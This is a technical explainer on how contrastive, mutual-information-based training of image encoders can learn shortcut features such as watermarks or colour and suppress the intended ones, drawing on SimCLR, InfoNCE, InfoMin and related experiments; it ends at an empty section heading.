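# Shortcut features in mutual-information representation learning

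## Mutual information, views and contrastive training

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabeled data. The training software makes two views of each item, such as two crops of one photograph, and the network learns to match each view with its partner among views of other items. The trained network turns any new image into a vector of numbers, and engineers build classifiers, search engines and image-reading chatbots that use these vectors. They assume that the network can match views only by detecting what they depict.

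Two views can share features other than the one the network is meant to learn. For example, two crops of a photograph may both contain a dog and a photo agency's watermark. If few other photographs in the collection carry that watermark, it alone is enough to match the crops. The designers wanted the network to represent the dog, so the dog is the *intended feature*. The watermark is a *shortcut*, a feature that lowers the training loss but is not the intended feature and may stop correlating with it in new conditions, such as when photographs of dogs come from another agency. A network can encode both features, which does little harm. *Feature suppression* is worse, because the network fails to encode the dog when the watermark is enough for the training task.

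### Counting what two views share

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, give the standard definition, which with logarithms to base 2 comes out in bits:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

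The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would occur together by chance. Equivalently, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, which is the uncertainty (entropy) in $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known.

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show dogs and half show cats, and each carries one of four equally common watermarks, independently of the animal. Every crop shows both the animal and the watermark, and two crops of the same photograph have nothing else in common. Both crops show a dog half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the crops were chosen independently. The ratio is 2, and the same holds for cats, so the animal contributes $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of mutual information. Both crops show a given watermark a quarter of the time, compared with a sixteenth for independent crops. That ratio is 4, so the watermark contributes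 2 of the 3 bits the views share. If the crops were so tight that the animals they appeared to show matched only 90% of the time, the animal's contribution would fall to about 0.53 bits.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) puts the information content of a real photograph at perhaps thousands of bits, while a class label with 1,024 possible values contains 10 bits.

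The network being trained is the *encoder*, and the vector it outputs for an input is the *representation*. Tschannen and colleagues describe the common set-up, which takes two views $v_1$ and $v_2$ of one item, encodes each, and adjusts the encoders (often a single shared network) to maximize the mutual information between the two representations. The views can be the top and bottom halves of an image, different colour channels, or an earlier and a later stretch of a sequence. Encoding cannot create shared information, so the mutual information between the representations cannot exceed that between the views.

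Nobody can compute mutual information directly for photographs, because the formula requires the probability of every possible image. Contrastive methods avoid this problem by training a model to guess which views come from the same image.

### One training step in SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which is still the usual textbook example of contrastive training.

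The software draws a batch of $N$ images, 4,096 by default. It makes two *views* of each image, 8,192 in total, by applying random *augmentations* that crop and resize the image, distort its colours, and blur it. Two views of the same image form a *positive pair*. For any given view, the 8,190 views of the other images are its *negatives*.

The encoder, a standard image network with the name ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers. The software then computes the cosine similarity between every two of these short vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a view $i$ with partner $j$ the loss is

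$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner, and the loss is small when that probability is near 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in similarity affects the probability. If the true partner has similarity 0.9 and the only two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.1, the model gives the partner a probability of 47% with $\tau = 1$ and 98% with $\tau = 0.1$.

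Gradient descent on this loss pulls $z_i$ towards its partner with a strength proportional to one minus the partner's probability, and pushes it away from each negative in proportion to the probability the model gives that negative. The push is therefore strongest from the negatives most similar to $z_i$. Both effects fade as the partner's probability approaches 1. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the projection head into the encoder, and the optimizer updates the weights of both. After training, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder.

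### InfoNCE and the bound

SimCLR's loss is a close variant of InfoNCE, the loss that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. InfoNCE starts from one view $v_1$ and a set of $K$ candidates, of which one is the true partner $v_2$ and the other $K-1$ come at random from other items. With a similarity score $s$ and a temperature, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s(v_1,v_2)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s(v_1,v_2^{(j)})/\tau)}\right]$$

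and it comes with a guarantee:

$$I(v_1;v_2)\;\geq\;\log K-\mathcal{L}$$

Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the loss is lowest when the exponentiated score is proportional to $p(v_2\mid v_1)/p(v_2)$, the ratio used to define mutual information. This ratio averages 1 over random negatives, so the negatives add about $K-1$ to the denominator. When $K$ is large, the loss is therefore roughly $\log K$ minus the mutual information, which is the average logarithm of the ratio over true pairs. Their derivation relied on an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues proved the bound without it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

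In the dogs and cats example, suppose an encoder reads the watermark perfectly and nothing else. Given 8 candidates, it can rule out those with a different watermark but must guess among the rest. Its average loss is about 1.32 bits, so the bound is $3-1.32=1.68$ bits, a little under the 2 bits that the watermark carries. Given 1,024 candidates, the same encoder has a loss of almost exactly 8 bits, and the bound is very nearly the full 2. An encoder that had learned nothing would spread its guesses evenly over the $K$ candidates and have a loss of $\log_2 K$, giving a bound of zero. More candidates tighten the bound, which is one reason the batches are so large, but the bound can never exceed $\log_2 K$, however much information the views share.

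### Linear probes

Researchers usually use a *linear probe* to check which features an encoder has kept, because a falling loss does not show this. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled examples, and measure accuracy on new ones. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, Chen and colleagues got 69.3% with a ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a version four times as wide.

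The same experiments give a reason not to judge a representation by its loss. With a temperature of 0.1, SimCLR picked out the true partner 87.8% of the time and its probe accuracy was 64.4%. Without the normalization that turns a dot product into a cosine, matching accuracy rose to 92.1% but probe accuracy fell to 57.0%. When the researchers used each augmentation alone, the model could match views almost perfectly, but none of the resulting representations was good. They conjectured that, with cropping alone, the network may have used colour as a "shortcut" (their word), because two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours and a colour histogram is enough to tell photographs apart. Adding colour distortion to the crops helped a great deal.

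A probe can miss information that an encoder has captured. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on speech and probed it for phones, the basic sounds of speech. A linear probe reached 64.6%, but a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained entirely on the labels. So a low score on a linear probe can mean that the information is present but a linear classifier can't extract it. The result also depends on which layer is probed. When Chen and colleagues added rotation to the augmentations, the projection head discarded information about the rotation that the encoder had kept. A small classifier could recover the rotation from the encoder's output $h$ 67.6% of the time, but from the head's output only 25.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

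A good probe score is also a limited guide to how well an encoder will work in later uses. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models. The rank correlation between an encoder's probe accuracy and the combined model's average benchmark score was between 0.48 and 0.59.

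### From stereograms to captions

The idea predates modern deep learning. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton gave small network modules adjacent patches of an image and trained them to produce outputs that agreed. The images were stereograms, in which depth appears only as a displacement between two fields of random dots. Neighbouring patches had depth in common, so the modules learned to represent it without prior knowledge of a third dimension.

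The worry about shortcuts is just as old. In *Learning to categorize objects using temporal coherence*, Becker applied the same principle to successive moments in time and listed its drawbacks. She wrote that if any simpler structure persists over time, "the network will invariably discover it". For example, if the classes differ in average brightness, the network can separate them by brightness alone.

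Contrastive predictive coding, the 2018 method of van den Oord and colleagues, applied the principle to large networks. It encodes a sequence, summarizes the past in a context vector, and uses InfoNCE to pick out the true future from random alternatives. The method worked on speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. SimCLR then showed that random augmentations could replace the special architectures that earlier image methods needed.

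OpenAI's CLIP replaced the second crop with a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. The loss measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the temperature is learned during training. The team first tried predicting the words of the caption, but switching to matching made learning about four times as efficient, measured by accuracy on ImageNet without any ImageNet training. To classify an image in that setting, CLIP encodes the class names as text and chooses the one closest to the image.

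### Training without negatives

Several well-known methods match views without using negatives. They need another way to prevent *collapse*, where the encoder gives every input the same vector and all views match trivially. BYOL trains one network, through a small extra predictor, to match the output of a slowly updated average of itself. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher's output on different crops. Barlow Twins pushes the correlations between the two views' output dimensions towards the identity matrix, so that each dimension agrees with its counterpart and with no other. VICReg penalizes low variance and high covariance. The entropy form of mutual information connects these methods to InfoNCE. Matching the views lowers $H(Z_1\mid Z_2)$, the uncertainty about one representation given the other, and something else must keep $H(Z_1)$ high. Negatives do that in SimCLR. Sabby,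 Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, argue that the penalties in Barlow Twins and VICReg, and less directly the predictor in BYOL, act as substitutes for the $H(Z_1)$ term. Their argument for BYOL's alternating updates assumes a concavity that they acknowledge does not hold globally in deep networks. These methods are best seen as approximate forms of mutual-information maximization. For DINO, this view rests on an analogy with BYOL, which has the same student–teacher design.

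### What pretraining uses now

Matching views remains common, mostly in the form used by CLIP. *RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP and its successors SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as predominantly contrastive. SigLIP scores each image–caption pair separately with a sigmoid loss, whereas CLIP scores each pair relative to other candidates. New work also starts from contrastive objectives. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) pairs images with hand movements to train robots, using a contrastive loss chosen after comparing variants trained from the same checkpoint on the same dataset. *Contrastive Latent Representation Learning with Denoising Score Matching* (Marouani, Bartosh and Naesseth, 2026) derives a new method directly from mutual information and replaces explicit negatives with a small network that estimates the repulsion they would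 provide.

The DINO models lead a family of image-only encoders that train on multiple views without negatives. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scale up the original recipe, according to *PoseBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well vision models register pose. DINOv2 also adds a masked objective on image patches and trains on 142 million curated images (*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, 2026).

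Masked modelling is the main alternative to matching views. A masked autoencoder hides random patches of an image, encodes the visible ones, and trains a light decoder to fill in the missing pixels. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) treats this as a separate family from the contrastive and non-contrastive methods. I-JEPA falls between masked modelling and view matching because it hides regions of an image but predicts the encoder's representation of them from the visible surroundings, rather than their pixels. V-JEPA 2.1 does something similar for video.

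Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, rely heavily on contrastively trained encoders. Heinrich and colleagues list PaliGemma, NVILA and Qwen3-VL among those that take their vision encoder from the SigLIP family, and note that developers rarely choose DINOv3. The visual information available to such a model therefore depends first on an encoder that learned mainly by matching pictures to captions.

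## What the objective rewards and what the choice of views decides

Mutual information measures how many bits two views share, regardless of what those bits describe. In the collection of dog and cat photographs described above, the watermark contributes 2 bits and the animal 1, so an encoder with room for only one of them would score higher with the watermark. However, the definition of mutual information doesn't limit the encoder's capacity. By the chain rule, $I(X;Y,Z)=I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)$, and the contributions of independent features add up. An encoder that encodes only the watermark reaches 2 bits, and one that also encodes the animal reaches 3, so a perfect maximizer of mutual information would keep both.

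So if a trained network fails to represent the dog, the cause must lie in how training approximates mutual information, not in mutual information itself. That approximation depends on the form of the loss, the size of the output vector, the architecture, and the path gradient descent takes. Before training, the designers' choice of views also determines which features are available to match.

### Encoders with equal mutual information

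Mutual information stays the same when a smooth invertible function transforms either variable, because such a function loses no information. Tschannen and colleagues used this fact to test how much mutual information explains about contrastive training. They split each 28-by-28-pixel image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into top and bottom halves and used these as the two views. After training, they fitted a linear probe to the representation of the top half and measured how often it recognized the digit. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half gets about 85%, and a small network trained with labels gets about 94%.

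Their first encoders were invertible by construction. Any setting of the weights, including the untrained one, gives the highest mutual information that the two halves allow, so an exact measure of it would have provided no gradient. But the estimate rose during training, and the probe's accuracy rose past the raw-pixel baseline. The researchers then trained the same architecture to make the digit as hard as possible for a linear classifier to read. Accuracy fell well below the baseline, although these encoders also preserved all the information. As a thought experiment, the paper considers PNG compression, which also maximizes mutual information because it is lossless. A linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed files.

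In a further experiment, the encoders could lose information but started close to the identity function, which loses none. The researchers added the same faint random noise to both halves of each image, so that discarding anything would lower the true mutual information. Training still made the encoders steadily harder to invert, while the mutual-information estimate and the probe accuracy rose. The noise was an irrelevant feature, much like a watermark, and training weakened part of it, so carrying many shared bits is evidently not enough to get a feature into the representation.

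The scoring function, or critic, also matters, and a more flexible one allows a tighter bound on mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues compared a bilinear critic, $x^\top W y$, with one that passes each representation through its own small network before taking a dot product, and with a single network that takes both representations as input. The single network gave the tightest bound on one of the two estimators they tried, but its encoders barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the best probe accuracy with a looser bound. One plausible reason is that a powerful critic can untangle the representations itself, so the encoder doesn't have to untangle them as much. Encoder architecture mattered too. When the estimate was held at the same value, convolutional encoders clearly outperformed fully connected ones, even though both reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

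These are small experiments on half-digits. They show that mutual information does not determine which information a linear probe can easily read from a representation. They don't show a feature disappearing, because an invertible encoder keeps all the information about the digit.

### A perfect loss without the intended feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while discarding a feature completely.

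In their model, $n$ independent features $z^1,\dots,z^n$ determine each image, and each feature is a random point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The encoder's output is a point on a sphere of the same dimension. The encoder *suppresses* feature $j$ if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value $z^j$ takes. It *distinguishes* feature $j$ if different values of $z^j$ always lead to outputs in separate regions. With an unlimited number of negatives, and leaving aside constants, the InfoNCE loss becomes

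$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is a negative. The first term measures alignment and is zero when partners land on the same point. The second measures how evenly the outputs cover the sphere, and Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola had already proved that it is lowest when they are spread uniformly.

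Robinson and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, for any feature $j$, one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it both attain the minimum of this loss. Their proof uses an encoder that recovers a single feature $z^k$ from the view and outputs it unchanged. Two views of one image have the same $z^k$, so their outputs coincide and the first term is zero. Since $z^k$ is uniform on the sphere, the outputs are uniform too, which minimizes the second term. The encoder therefore attains the minimum for every $k$. It distinguishes feature $j$ when $k=j$ and suppresses it for any other $k$, because its output is then independent of $z^j$.

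The result depends on several assumptions. The features must be independent, and each must be uniform on a sphere that matches the output. Two different images must never produce the same view, and the augmentations must sometimes leave an image unchanged. The encoder can be any measurable function, even one that a real network could not learn. Four equally common watermarks do not meet these conditions, because an encoder that uses only the watermark can place images at just four points. In this example, the ideal encoder also retains the animal, because separating all eight combinations of animal and watermark spreads the outputs further. With a temperature of 0.1 and evenly spaced points, this separation lowers the limiting loss by almost exactly 1 bit, the amount that the animal contributes.

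Proposition 1 better describes features detailed enough that any one of them distinguishes all the images, such as the exact layout of a background. The proposition does not contradict the chain rule, because a continuous feature that both views share perfectly already carries infinite mutual information, so a second one cannot raise the total.

It is also only an existence result. It shows that an encoder can optimize the objective perfectly and still suppress features, so more training or more data may not fix the problem. It does not show which of the equally good encoders gradient descent will find. Robinson and colleagues found that, among encoders trained on synthetic images, those with lower loss were better at recognizing colour and worse at recognizing shape.

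### Sufficient and minimal sufficient encoders

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, define two properties that make it easier to discuss what an encoder keeps. An encoder $f_1$ is *sufficient* if it preserves everything that one view reveals about the other:

$$I(f_1(v_1);v_2)=I(v_1;v_2)$$

It is *minimal sufficient* if, among all sufficient encoders, it retains the least information about its own input, $I(f_1(v_1);v_1)$.

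For the dog and cat photographs, a sufficient encoder has to represent both the animal and the watermark, so a network that suppresses the animal is not sufficient. A minimal sufficient encoder also drops whatever is specific to one view, such as the position of the crop or the amount of blur. It still keeps the watermark, because both views contain it.

The mutual information between the views doesn't penalize extra information, so only experiments can show whether training produces minimal encoders. The invertible encoders in the MNIST experiment were sufficient and kept all the information in their input. In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary contrastive training produces nearly minimal encoders, because each view's only supervision comes from the other view. They added penalties to SimCLR to remove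 information the views don't share. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 85.8% to between 85.9% and 86.2%, which they take as a sign that there was little left to remove.

In the SimCLR experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the projection head discarded most of the encoder's information about added noise, as it did with the rotations described earlier. The vector that enters the loss is thus fairly close to minimal in this respect, but the encoder's output, which engineers keep, holds much more of this information.

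### InfoMin and the inverted U

If encoders are minimal sufficient, then choosing the views amounts to choosing the contents of the representation. Tian and colleagues asked which views are best for a task with label $y$. Their answer, the InfoMin principle, is to have the views share as little as possible while each still contains everything the original input $x$ reveals about the label:

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

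At the optimum, $I(v_1;v_2)=I(x;y)$, which means that the views share only the label information. Since $v_2$ already contains all the label information, $v_1$ can add none, so the chain rule gives $I(v_1;v_2)=I(v_2;y)+I(v_1;v_2\mid y)$. The constraint fixes the first term at $I(x;y)$, and the second term is zero when the views share nothing beyond the label.

Telling dogs from cats takes 1 bit of information, and the crops in each pair in the example share 3 bits. Erasing the watermark from one crop of each pair leaves only the 1 bit the task needs. Cropping so tightly that the animal is unrecognizable reduces the shared information below 1 bit and makes the representation worse. Accuracy should therefore follow an inverted U, rising as engineers remove irrelevant shared information and falling once they start to remove information the task needs.

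Suppose, though, that a photo agency wants to use the same network to trace pictures to their owners. Its label is the watermark, so its ideal views share the watermark's 2 bits but not the animal. Views that are ideal for one task are useless for the other. Engineers need to know the task to apply InfoMin, but the appeal of pretraining is that they can do it before they know the task.

Tian and colleagues found the inverted U in several settings. They cut pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs, at offsets from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on two image-classification benchmarks peaked at an offset of 128. On ImageNet, accuracy also peaked at intermediate strengths of cropping and of colour distortion. Augmentations designed on this principle raised probe accuracy on ImageNet to 73.0% with a ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. These curves plot accuracy against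 the InfoNCE estimate, which depends on the network, so the researchers changed only the views within each plot.

One of their experiments split each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removes, and used these as the two views. The estimated mutual information was highest at a blur width of 0.7. Widening the blur from there lowered the estimate, while accuracy first improved and then fell. Narrowing the blur also lowered the estimate, but accuracy only got worse. Two pairs of views can therefore have the same estimated mutual information and still produce encoders of different quality, because they share different information.

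The researchers also tried to learn good views automatically. They trained a small invertible network to recode each image's colour channels and minimize the estimated mutual information between them, while training two encoders to maximize it. Without labels, training was unstable and the recoding usually removed too much information. When the network recoded the standard red, green and blue channels, accuracy on STL-10, a benchmark with ten classes, was 82.4% with a spread of 3.2 points, compared with 81.5% for the untouched channels. When it recoded a format that separates brightness from colour, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.3%. The researchers then added 5,000 labelled images, which supplied the knowledge of the task that the principle requires. The recoding now had to preserve the class, and accuracy rose to 86.0% for the red, green and blue channels and 87.0% for the other format.

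### When the background crowds out the digit

Tian and colleagues built an artificial dataset, Colorful Moving-MNIST, to control what the views share. In each video, a handwritten digit drifts across a photograph and bounces off the edges. The first view is the first ten frames. The second is a single image based on the twentieth frame. For this image, the researchers kept some of three factors (the digit, its position and the background) and replaced the rest at random. They trained a small convolutional network to match the views in batches of 128, then froze it and trained a linear classifier or regressor for each factor.

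| What the two views share | Digit error | Background error | Error in digit position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 pixels |
| Background and position | 88.8% | 53.8% | 15.9 pixels |
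| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| Training with labels, for comparison | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 pixels |

When the views shared only the digit, the probe misread it 16.8% of the time. Whenever they also shared the background, the error was about 88%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. This near-total loss of the digit is an example of feature suppression, because the digit was still available to match in those runs. It also added to the mutual information between the views, so an encoder that maximized mutual information would have kept it.

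Tian and colleagues suggest that the background may dominate because it carries more bits, making it a "shortcut" for the training task. The arithmetic supports this for the digit, whose class supplies at most 3.3 of the 7 bits needed to pick one partner out of 128 candidates. A background photograph, by contrast, is usually unique in the batch.

The results for digit and position fit this explanation less well. The digit is 28 pixels wide on a canvas 64 pixels wide, so it can occupy more than a thousand positions, which amounts to about 10 bits. Yet when the views shared both factors, the network learned to recognize the digit but located it hardly better than when the views did not share position. To use position, the network has to extrapolate a bouncing path ten frames ahead, which is presumably harder than recognizing a shape. What a network learns seems to depend on both the number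 of shared bits and how hard they are to extract.

The experiment used tiny networks and factors that were independent by design, whereas the factors in most photographs are not independent. It shows that one shared feature can eliminate another in practice, but not how often this happens in large models.

### Everything the augmentation leaves alone counts as content

With real photographs, engineers can't swap factors one at a time, so they choose augmentations that they hope will change the irrelevant features and preserve the rest. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) works out what an ideal encoder learns in that case.

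They suppose that hidden variables $z=(c,s)$ generate each image through a smooth invertible function. *Content*, $c$, is the part that augmentation never changes, and *style*, $s$, is the part that it may change. Their main theorem concerns an encoder $g$ that outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

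where $\tilde{x}$ is the augmented view and $H$ is entropy. The first term pulls the two views together and the second spreads the outputs out, as InfoNCE does when it has many negatives. The theorem states that $g(x)$ is then an invertible function of $c$. In other words, the representation contains all of the content and none of the style, except what the content itself reveals about the style.

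The proof first shows that a function of content alone, with uniformly distributed outputs, attains the minimum. Any other minimizer must also give both views the same output and have uniformly distributed outputs. If its output depended on style anywhere, the augmentation would sometimes change that output, and the views would no longer match. If it merged different values of the content, it could not meet the conditions for a smooth map onto a uniform distribution. The proof allows the content variables to depend on one another and style to depend on content.

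The definition of content does not depend on meaning. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs images. A watermark repeated across the whole photograph survives cropping, and recolouring changes its tint but not its pattern. If the blur is mild enough to keep the watermark legible, its identity is content in the same sense as the dog's species, so under the theorem an ideal encoder is guaranteed to represent it. A small logo in one corner is a mixed case, because many crops miss it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content and what counts as style, and they advise particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

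This theorem guarantees that the encoder keeps all content, whereas Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can drop a feature without raising the loss. The results differ mainly because they assume different amounts of room in the encoder's output. The content theorem gives the encoder one output dimension for each content variable, though in practice nobody knows the right number. In Robinson and colleagues' construction, a single feature is enough to fill the entire output sphere. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder too few dimensions, it learned a mixture that left out part of the content. With too many, it used the surplus for style, because that raised the entropy.

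The theorem's other conditions are also demanding. The hidden variables must be continuous, so an object's class does not strictly qualify. Every style variable must have some chance of changing and must be able to change freely within some range. The result also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the global minimum.

In simulations that met these conditions, the content could be recovered almost perfectly from the representation, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The researchers then used rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and colours. No augmentation changed the object's class, so the theorem predicts that every encoder should keep it. But with small crops alone, the probe identified the class 14% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while the background's hue was perfectly recoverable.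 Class accuracy was 42% with colour distortion alone and 100% with both augmentations together, when the background's hue could no longer be recovered.

When the researchers made views by changing the hidden variables and rendering the object again, class accuracy was 100% every time. They attribute the failures with ordinary augmentations to shortcuts. Colour distortion, for example, produces combinations of colours that never occur in the original images, and the model can match views using any regularity that survives the distortion instead of the class.

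### Colour distortion in SimCLR

The same pattern appears on real photographs. In views made only by cropping, colour counts as content, and Chen and colleagues suspected that SimCLR used it as a shortcut. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), the paper that introduced BYOL, measures the effect of removing only the colour augmentations. SimCLR's probe accuracy on ImageNet falls from 67.9% to 45.7%, and to 40.3% when cropping is the only augmentation. BYOL's falls less, from 72.5% to 63.4%, and to 59.4% with cropping alone. BYOL does not have to tell an image apart from negatives, so it may gain less from a feature that is mainly useful for separating images, but these figures alone can't establish that.

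The strength of the distortion also matters. As Chen and colleagues increased the colour distortion from one-eighth of their standard setting to the full setting, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. The second network could already learn from the labels which features were relevant, so distorting the colours mostly removed useful evidence. Contrastive training has no labels, so the distortion also has to rule out some of the features that labels would.

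Colour distortion is not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues reported 56.3% for cropping with colour distortion and 18.8% for colour distortion alone. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In its model, a crop that contains only one kind of object can closely resemble a crop from another image of the same class, and adding colour distortion halves the smallest distance between them. If the view includes several kinds of object, as an uncropped photograph often does, the distortion helps much less.

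Training an encoder to ignore colour can hurt its performance on tasks that depend on colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the example of telling red cars from yellow ones. *Feature Dropout* (2022) adds that engineers could make encoders ignore colour by converting every image to greyscale, but generally don't because many tasks need it. SimCLR's augmentations suit ImageNet because the people who selected them measured success on ImageNet. Nobody used ImageNet's labels to train the encoder, but the choice of views still introduced knowledge of the task.

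### Useful information that only one view contains

Stronger augmentations can remove a shortcut, but they also leave the views with less in common. Wang and colleagues analysed what this costs. For a later task $T$, they proved that a minimal sufficient representation $z_1^{\min}$ of the first view satisfies

$$I(v_1;T)=I(z_1^{\min};T)+I(v_1;T\mid v_2)$$

The last term is the information about the task that the first view contains and the second does not, and the representation loses all of it. If one crop shows a dog's muzzle and the other its flank, this term includes whatever only the muzzle reveals about the breed. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video and its soundtrack, which share enough information to identify a person but not to track a moving object. This loss does not involve a shortcut, because the training task never required the lost information, whereas feature suppression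 removes information that the views share.

To test the idea, they added a second objective to SimCLR that rewards the encoder for retaining more of its input, in one version by reconstructing the image. When they trained on CIFAR-10, the added objective barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 (from 85.76% to 85.78%), but raised it from 42.8% to 54.2% on a dataset of flower species and from 92.4% to 95.8% on traffic signs. The gains were smaller when they trained on ImageNet, where flower accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.5%. Longer training without the added objective improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average on the other datasets, as expected if the encoder was gradually discarding information that the views did not share.

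Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the unshared information matters mainly when an encoder is used on a different kind of data, and that retaining more of the input can bring in noise. Accuracy fell again when they gave the extra objective too much weight. Supervised learning has the same problem, because class labels also leave out information that other tasks need. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with labels and added a term that preserves more of the input, its accuracy on the flowers rose from 46.1% to 53.2%.

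## How a few easy bits can exhaust the loss

An exact measure of mutual information keeps rising as an encoder captures more of what two views share, but the InfoNCE bound cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ candidates. The loss is *saturated* when it is so low that the encoder has almost no incentive to learn more features, and a single shortcut can be enough to saturate it.

### A mark that identifies its photograph

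Suppose the network must find the true partner among 1,024 candidates. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10 bits. Now suppose every photograph in the dog and cat collection carries a random mark that appears in both of its views and is unrelated to the animal. An 8-bit mark has 256 possible values, so on average about four of the 1,023 negatives share the true partner's mark. An ideal scorer that uses only the mark rules out every candidate with a different mark and assigns equal probability to the rest. If $M$ negatives share the mark, its loss is $\log_2(1+M)$, which averages about 2.2 bits. A 16-bit mark has 65,536 possible values, and the average loss falls to about 0.016 bits.

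| Random mark | Negatives with the same mark | Loss from the mark alone | Average pull towards the partner | Further drop from also telling dogs from cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 10 bits | 0.999 | 1.0 bit |
| 8 bits | 4.0 | 2.2 bits | 0.75 | 0.78 bits |
| 16 bits | 0.016 | 0.016 bits | 0.008 | 0.008 bits |

As before, the pull is one minus the partner's probability. Telling dogs from cats lowers the loss by one bit when there is no mark, but by less than a hundredth of a bit when the views share a 16-bit mark, even though they share just as much information about the animal. The mutual information between the views is now 17 bits, but the bound cannot exceed 10 bits, and the mark alone raises it to 9.98 bits.

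The average pull comes from only a few views. With a 16-bit mark, about 98.5% of views face no other candidate with the same mark, so the partner's probability is 1 and the gradient is zero. Of 1,024 views, about 16 have a negative that shares their mark, and in half of those cases the negative also shows the same animal. Telling dogs from cats therefore lowers the loss for only about eight views. These figures assume that the network learns the mark first, which depends on how easy each feature is to learn.

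The table also assumes that scores can grow without limit, whereas SimCLR's cosine similarities cannot exceed 1. If the partner has similarity 1 and all 1,023 negatives lie at right angles to the view, the loss is

$$\log_2\left(1+1023\,e^{-1/\tau}\right)$$

This floor is 0.07 bits at a temperature of 0.1 but 3.0 bits at 0.2, and further features can hardly lower it. The pulls and pushes still act at the floor, but they balance each other. So a loss can saturate well above zero, and short marks do more damage than the table suggests. At a temperature of 0.2, an encoder that uses only the 8-bit mark has a loss of about 3.55 bits. Using everything else in the photograph could lower that by a little under 0.6 bits, and telling dogs from cats lowers it by about 0.26.

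### Random bits in extra channels

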